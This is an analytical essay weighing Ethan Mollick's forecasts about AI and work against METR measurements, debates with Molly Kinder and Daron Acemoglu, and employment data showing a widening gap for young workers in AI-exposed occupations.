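Mollick's main evidence for speed comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR timed people on various tasks, then estimated the longest task an AI could complete from a single prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. In October 2026, Mollick wrote that this figure had grown from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, or about eight doublings. METR then said its methods could no longer measure the newest models accurately. Mollick added that other studies suggest a figure of 17 weeks or more.

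A 50% chance of success is a low standard for paid work, because someone has to check every result. On the Sana podcast, Mollick described similar gains as progress on long computer science tasks. That progress may not carry over to law or sales.

Mollick expects organizations to lag behind for several reasons. If AI lets someone make presentations in a tenth of the time, the firm still has to decide what to do with ten times as many presentations. Many software teams plan their work in two-week cycles, which no longer make sense if a programmer works many times faster. In the New York Times panel discussion *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (2026), he said that companies like Coca-Cola and Walmart have no obvious plan for reorganizing around agents. He expects a boom in start-ups but slower change elsewhere, which "gives us time to react."

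At the end of 2025, Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that AI had probably not yet caused large changes in the labor market. Even if AI development stopped, he said, ten years of disruption would follow as people worked out how to use it. By September 2026, he thought the latest models could reliably do weeks of human work when properly guided. But in November he told Mills, "It's not like everything is happening immediately." A week later, he called the current phase exciting but wondered "a bit anxiously" how long it would last.

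Asked at the end of 2025 whether AI would have a significant impact on the labor force, Mollick said he wished he had a crystal ball. He often points out how badly experts have predicted AI's progress. In *The Next Phase of AI*, an excerpt from *Co-Existence*, Mollick (2026) recalls that some of the world's best forecasters were asked in 2022 when an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. He said in one interview that they saw a 2.5% chance of this by 2025, and in another that 2.5% of them expected it. Those are different claims, but either way most of the forecasters were wrong, because models from Google and OpenAI reached gold in 2025.

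Mollick makes conditional forecasts because he can't predict how good AI will get. In December 2025 he said that existing models could transform all work gradually over about ten years, but that if agents worked as well as AI companies hoped, change would come "slowly and then all at once." This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it makes his view hard to prove wrong because it is compatible with both a calm job market and a sudden collapse.

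### The conversation with Molly Kinder

Mollick made those forecasts in a conversation with Molly Kinder, then a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, published it on 4 December 2025 as *AI and the Future of Work*, an episode of its podcast Your Undivided Attention. They agreed on most points. Kinder had just finished a study that found a stable labor market, and Mollick said he would have been "absolutely shocked" by a large effect so soon. Both thought that the hype was exaggerated but that AI would still change a great deal of work, and that governments and employers had time to influence how.

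Mollick and Kinder disagreed about how ready AI was. Kinder thought models' mistakes were a major reason workplaces were slow to adopt them. Mollick doubted that this was still true of the best models, and suspected that people were judging AI by older or weaker ones. Kinder also thought people overestimated how soon an agent could step into a remote worker's job, because most jobs depend on relationships and are much messier than coding. Mollick was more worried about people underestimating AI. He said agents had just started to work in the previous four months.

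Kinder's data showed the youngest workers' mix of occupations changing more, but she was cautious about the cause because some of that change may have started before ChatGPT. She feared that employers would cut entry-level jobs to save money and have nobody to promote three years later. In an interview published by Brookings (2025) that month, she said AI can increasingly do tasks that many white-collar careers start with, such as desk research, analysis and drafting.

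Mollick suggested that universities could add a kind of apprenticeship for office workers, with formal training and tests. Kinder objected that young people would then pay for the training while employers kept the savings from cutting junior jobs. She wanted incentives for employers to keep training people themselves. Her objection is good because Mollick's proposal would help juniors learn but give firms no new reason to hire them.

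Kinder has since left Brookings to run a new organization that deals with AI's effects on jobs. In *Enough Debate about the AI Jobpocalypse*, an August 2026 episode from the Center for Humane Technology, she argues that the economy is entering a "messy middle" in which disruption is uneven and hits some groups hard.

### Economists and skeptics

Mollick also debated Daron Acemoglu on the June 2026 panel. The New York Times condensed the discussion and added material from follow-up interviews, so some replies may be less spontaneous than they look. Mollick said that when he asks chatbots to describe the future of work, they usually invent a software developer called Marcus Chen, who goes to the office to supervise his AI agents. When Mollick asks why Chen needs to be there, the chatbots move him to a beach house, and eventually he just sits on the beach.

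Acemoglu asked how many people like Marcus Chen the American economy could employ, and said that 100 million people could not realistically work like that. He called the idea that people would mainly supervise agents "very unrealistic", and said it would be horrible if it came true. Mollick never answered the question about numbers. This is a problem for his idea of the conjurer because, even if directing agents is the best way to use AI, there may be far fewer such jobs than people who need one.

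The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence, with Acemoglu judging AI by its record and Mollick by what newer and better-designed systems could do. Acemoglu said AI had been a disaster in education so far, and that digital records seemed to have made health care less productive. He feared chatbots would do similar harm in medicine. Mollick replied that the discussion was no longer about chatbots. He agreed that students learn less when they use AI without guidance, but said AI tutors can help a lot. When Mollick praised AI's benefits for entrepreneurs, Acemoglu warned that too many people might start businesses, which is costly for the economy.

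The other comparisons are between separate statements, not direct exchanges, though Mollick has cited Erik Brynjolfsson's research on young workers. David Autor's main worry is that AI will make people's expertise less valuable. In a January 2026 interview quoted by Conversable Economist, he said that America is running out of workers, not jobs, but that a translator whose skill loses its value can't easily become a data scientist, even if the translator's children can. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) add that it is very hard to know which occupations will do well. That is close to Mollick's view of forecasting, though Autor pays more attention to what happens to people whose jobs "evolve".

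Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, is more optimistic than any of them. In a post for Labor Day 2026, he argued that AI "keeps stubbornly refusing to kill jobs." The share of Americans of prime working age with a job is near its record high, and software developers make up a growing share of workers. He expects that people will always have work keeping AI agents on track, a kind of job that Acemoglu finds unrealistic.

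### What the employment data show

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the study Kinder did with the Budget Lab at Yale. The researchers sorted occupations by AI exposure and tracked the mix of jobs for 33 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in exposed occupations should have fallen, but it hardly changed. Exposed workers also didn't make up a growing share of the unemployed. The researchers say their method might miss small effects but would detect very large ones. Their data also end before the coding agents of late 2025.

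*What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses more recent figures to compare unemployment rates across five groups of workers, divided by their exposure to AI. Since 2022, the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed group and 0.85 for the least exposed. This is good evidence against a wave of layoffs in exposed jobs, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. A Brookings review of the research points out that exposed jobs also differ from others in how easily people can do them remotely and how much tariffs affect them. AI could therefore have raised unemployment in the most exposed group while something else raised it in the least exposed.

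The most worrying figures are about young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their study of records from the payroll company ADP. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

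The 19% figure measures the gap between young workers' employment in exposed occupations and in others, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. If both started at 100, they ended at about 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Some graduates who could not find exposed jobs may have taken less exposed ones, which would widen the gap by both lowering the first number and raising the second.

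The decline seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more people leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as a veteran programmer's knowledge of which part of an old system will break if someone changes it. This fits Mollick's claim that it is a great time to be an expert.

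Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive, not causal. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for remote work and rising interest rates, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences predate widespread use of generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations falling after the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. With extra controls, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024. Because AI could do very little in 2022, it is a more plausible cause of this later decline.

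### How all of this can be true

Young workers are a small part of the workforce, so total employment can grow even when theirs falls. Suppose an exposed occupation has 1,000 workers, 80 of them under 26. If the young group shrinks by 11%, the occupation loses about nine people. If the other 920 workers increase by 2%, it gains about 18, so it grows overall even though it has become harder to enter.

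Hiring can also fall without raising an occupation's unemployment rate. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not raise the rate for any exposed occupation. A graduate who gives up on finding an analyst's job and works in a café counts as employed. SIEPR does report that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, though causes other than AI may have contributed.

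### From better work to wages and hiring

AI may help weaker workers most without making it easier for beginners to get hired. In the call center study that Mollick cites, new and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more issues an hour with AI. Yet Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that employment of young workers was falling in customer service, among other occupations. The two findings are compatible, because a firm whose beginners get through more calls may need fewer beginners.

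When AI helps less experienced people do a job well, the job can change in several ways. Suppose settling a difficult insurance claim used to take ten years' experience, and AI now lets a newcomer do it just as quickly. The insurance office could hire people it would once have turned away. With many more people able to do the work, it could also pay less, and experienced staff would lose their pay premium. If AI also makes everyone faster and the number of claims stays the same, the office needs fewer people. All three could happen at once, and an experiment that grades the quality of each settlement would show the same narrowing of the gap between newcomers and experienced staff whichever of them occurred.

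The result also depends on which part of the job AI takes over. If it handles the easy claims, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and their pay may rise. If it handles the hard ones, more people can do what remains and pay may fall. Autor hopes that AI will extend expertise to more workers. He argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that it could, and in the January interview he suggested that nurses and X-ray technicians could take on more skilled work. But licensing rules and employers would have to allow it.

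So far, young workers' employment has changed more than their base pay, which excludes bonuses. A large Danish study that SIEPR cites found that AI changed how workers divided their time but not their employment, hours or earnings. Workers may also struggle to get a share of any gains. In the conversation with Mollick, Kinder pointed out that union membership is only about 1% to 4% in the sectors most exposed to AI.

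### The case that Mollick overstates the speed

Most firms have changed little so far. According to SIEPR, the Census Bureau finds that only about 20% of American firms use AI, and 5% report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. Firms bought many personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic gains did not appear until the late 1990s, after firms had retrained workers and reorganized.

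Employment among translators is even harder to reconcile with predictions of fast displacement. Noahpinion reports that the number of translators has stayed about the same, although AI has been good at translation for years and the work is mostly text. If AI has not reduced employment there, a chart of the length of tasks it can complete is little help in predicting when it will do so elsewhere.

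Mollick can reply that he always expected organizations to be slow. The 20% figure also gives a small shop the same weight as a huge employer, and more than 40% of workers say they use AI at work. Still, slow adoption weakens his claim that AI was already good enough in 2025 to transform all work, because a firm that must reorganize for ten years before it benefits from AI needs more than the tool itself.

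### The case that Mollick understates displacement

When Mollick says that jobs evolve, he is mostly describing people who already have jobs. A senior engineer's job may well evolve into managing agents, but that does not help someone who never gets hired. The gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% in a year, and most of the data come from before companies had much experience with agents. Mollick does worry about juniors, but he usually treats their situation as a training problem, and better training will not solve it if firms need fewer juniors.

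Some displacement would never appear in layoff figures. Smith cites an estimate by The Economist that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI. But the layoff count leaves out people firms decided not to hire, and many of the new jobs are in building data centers and may not outlast the construction boom. On the panel with Mollick, Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta, said that her new company had no employees in its first 30 days. Before AI agents, she said, it would have needed dozens of people, as well as outside law firms and agencies.

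Her example challenges Mollick's belief that slow-moving firms give society time to react. Walmart may take years to reorganize, but new companies can start with far fewer people, and Mollick expects a boom in such companies. The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. SIEPR reports Ramp's finding that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the two years after adoption, and Smith says the pattern also holds for entry-level jobs. But Ramp's customers are not typical firms, and those that buy the most AI may have been growing anyway or taking business from competitors that then hired less.
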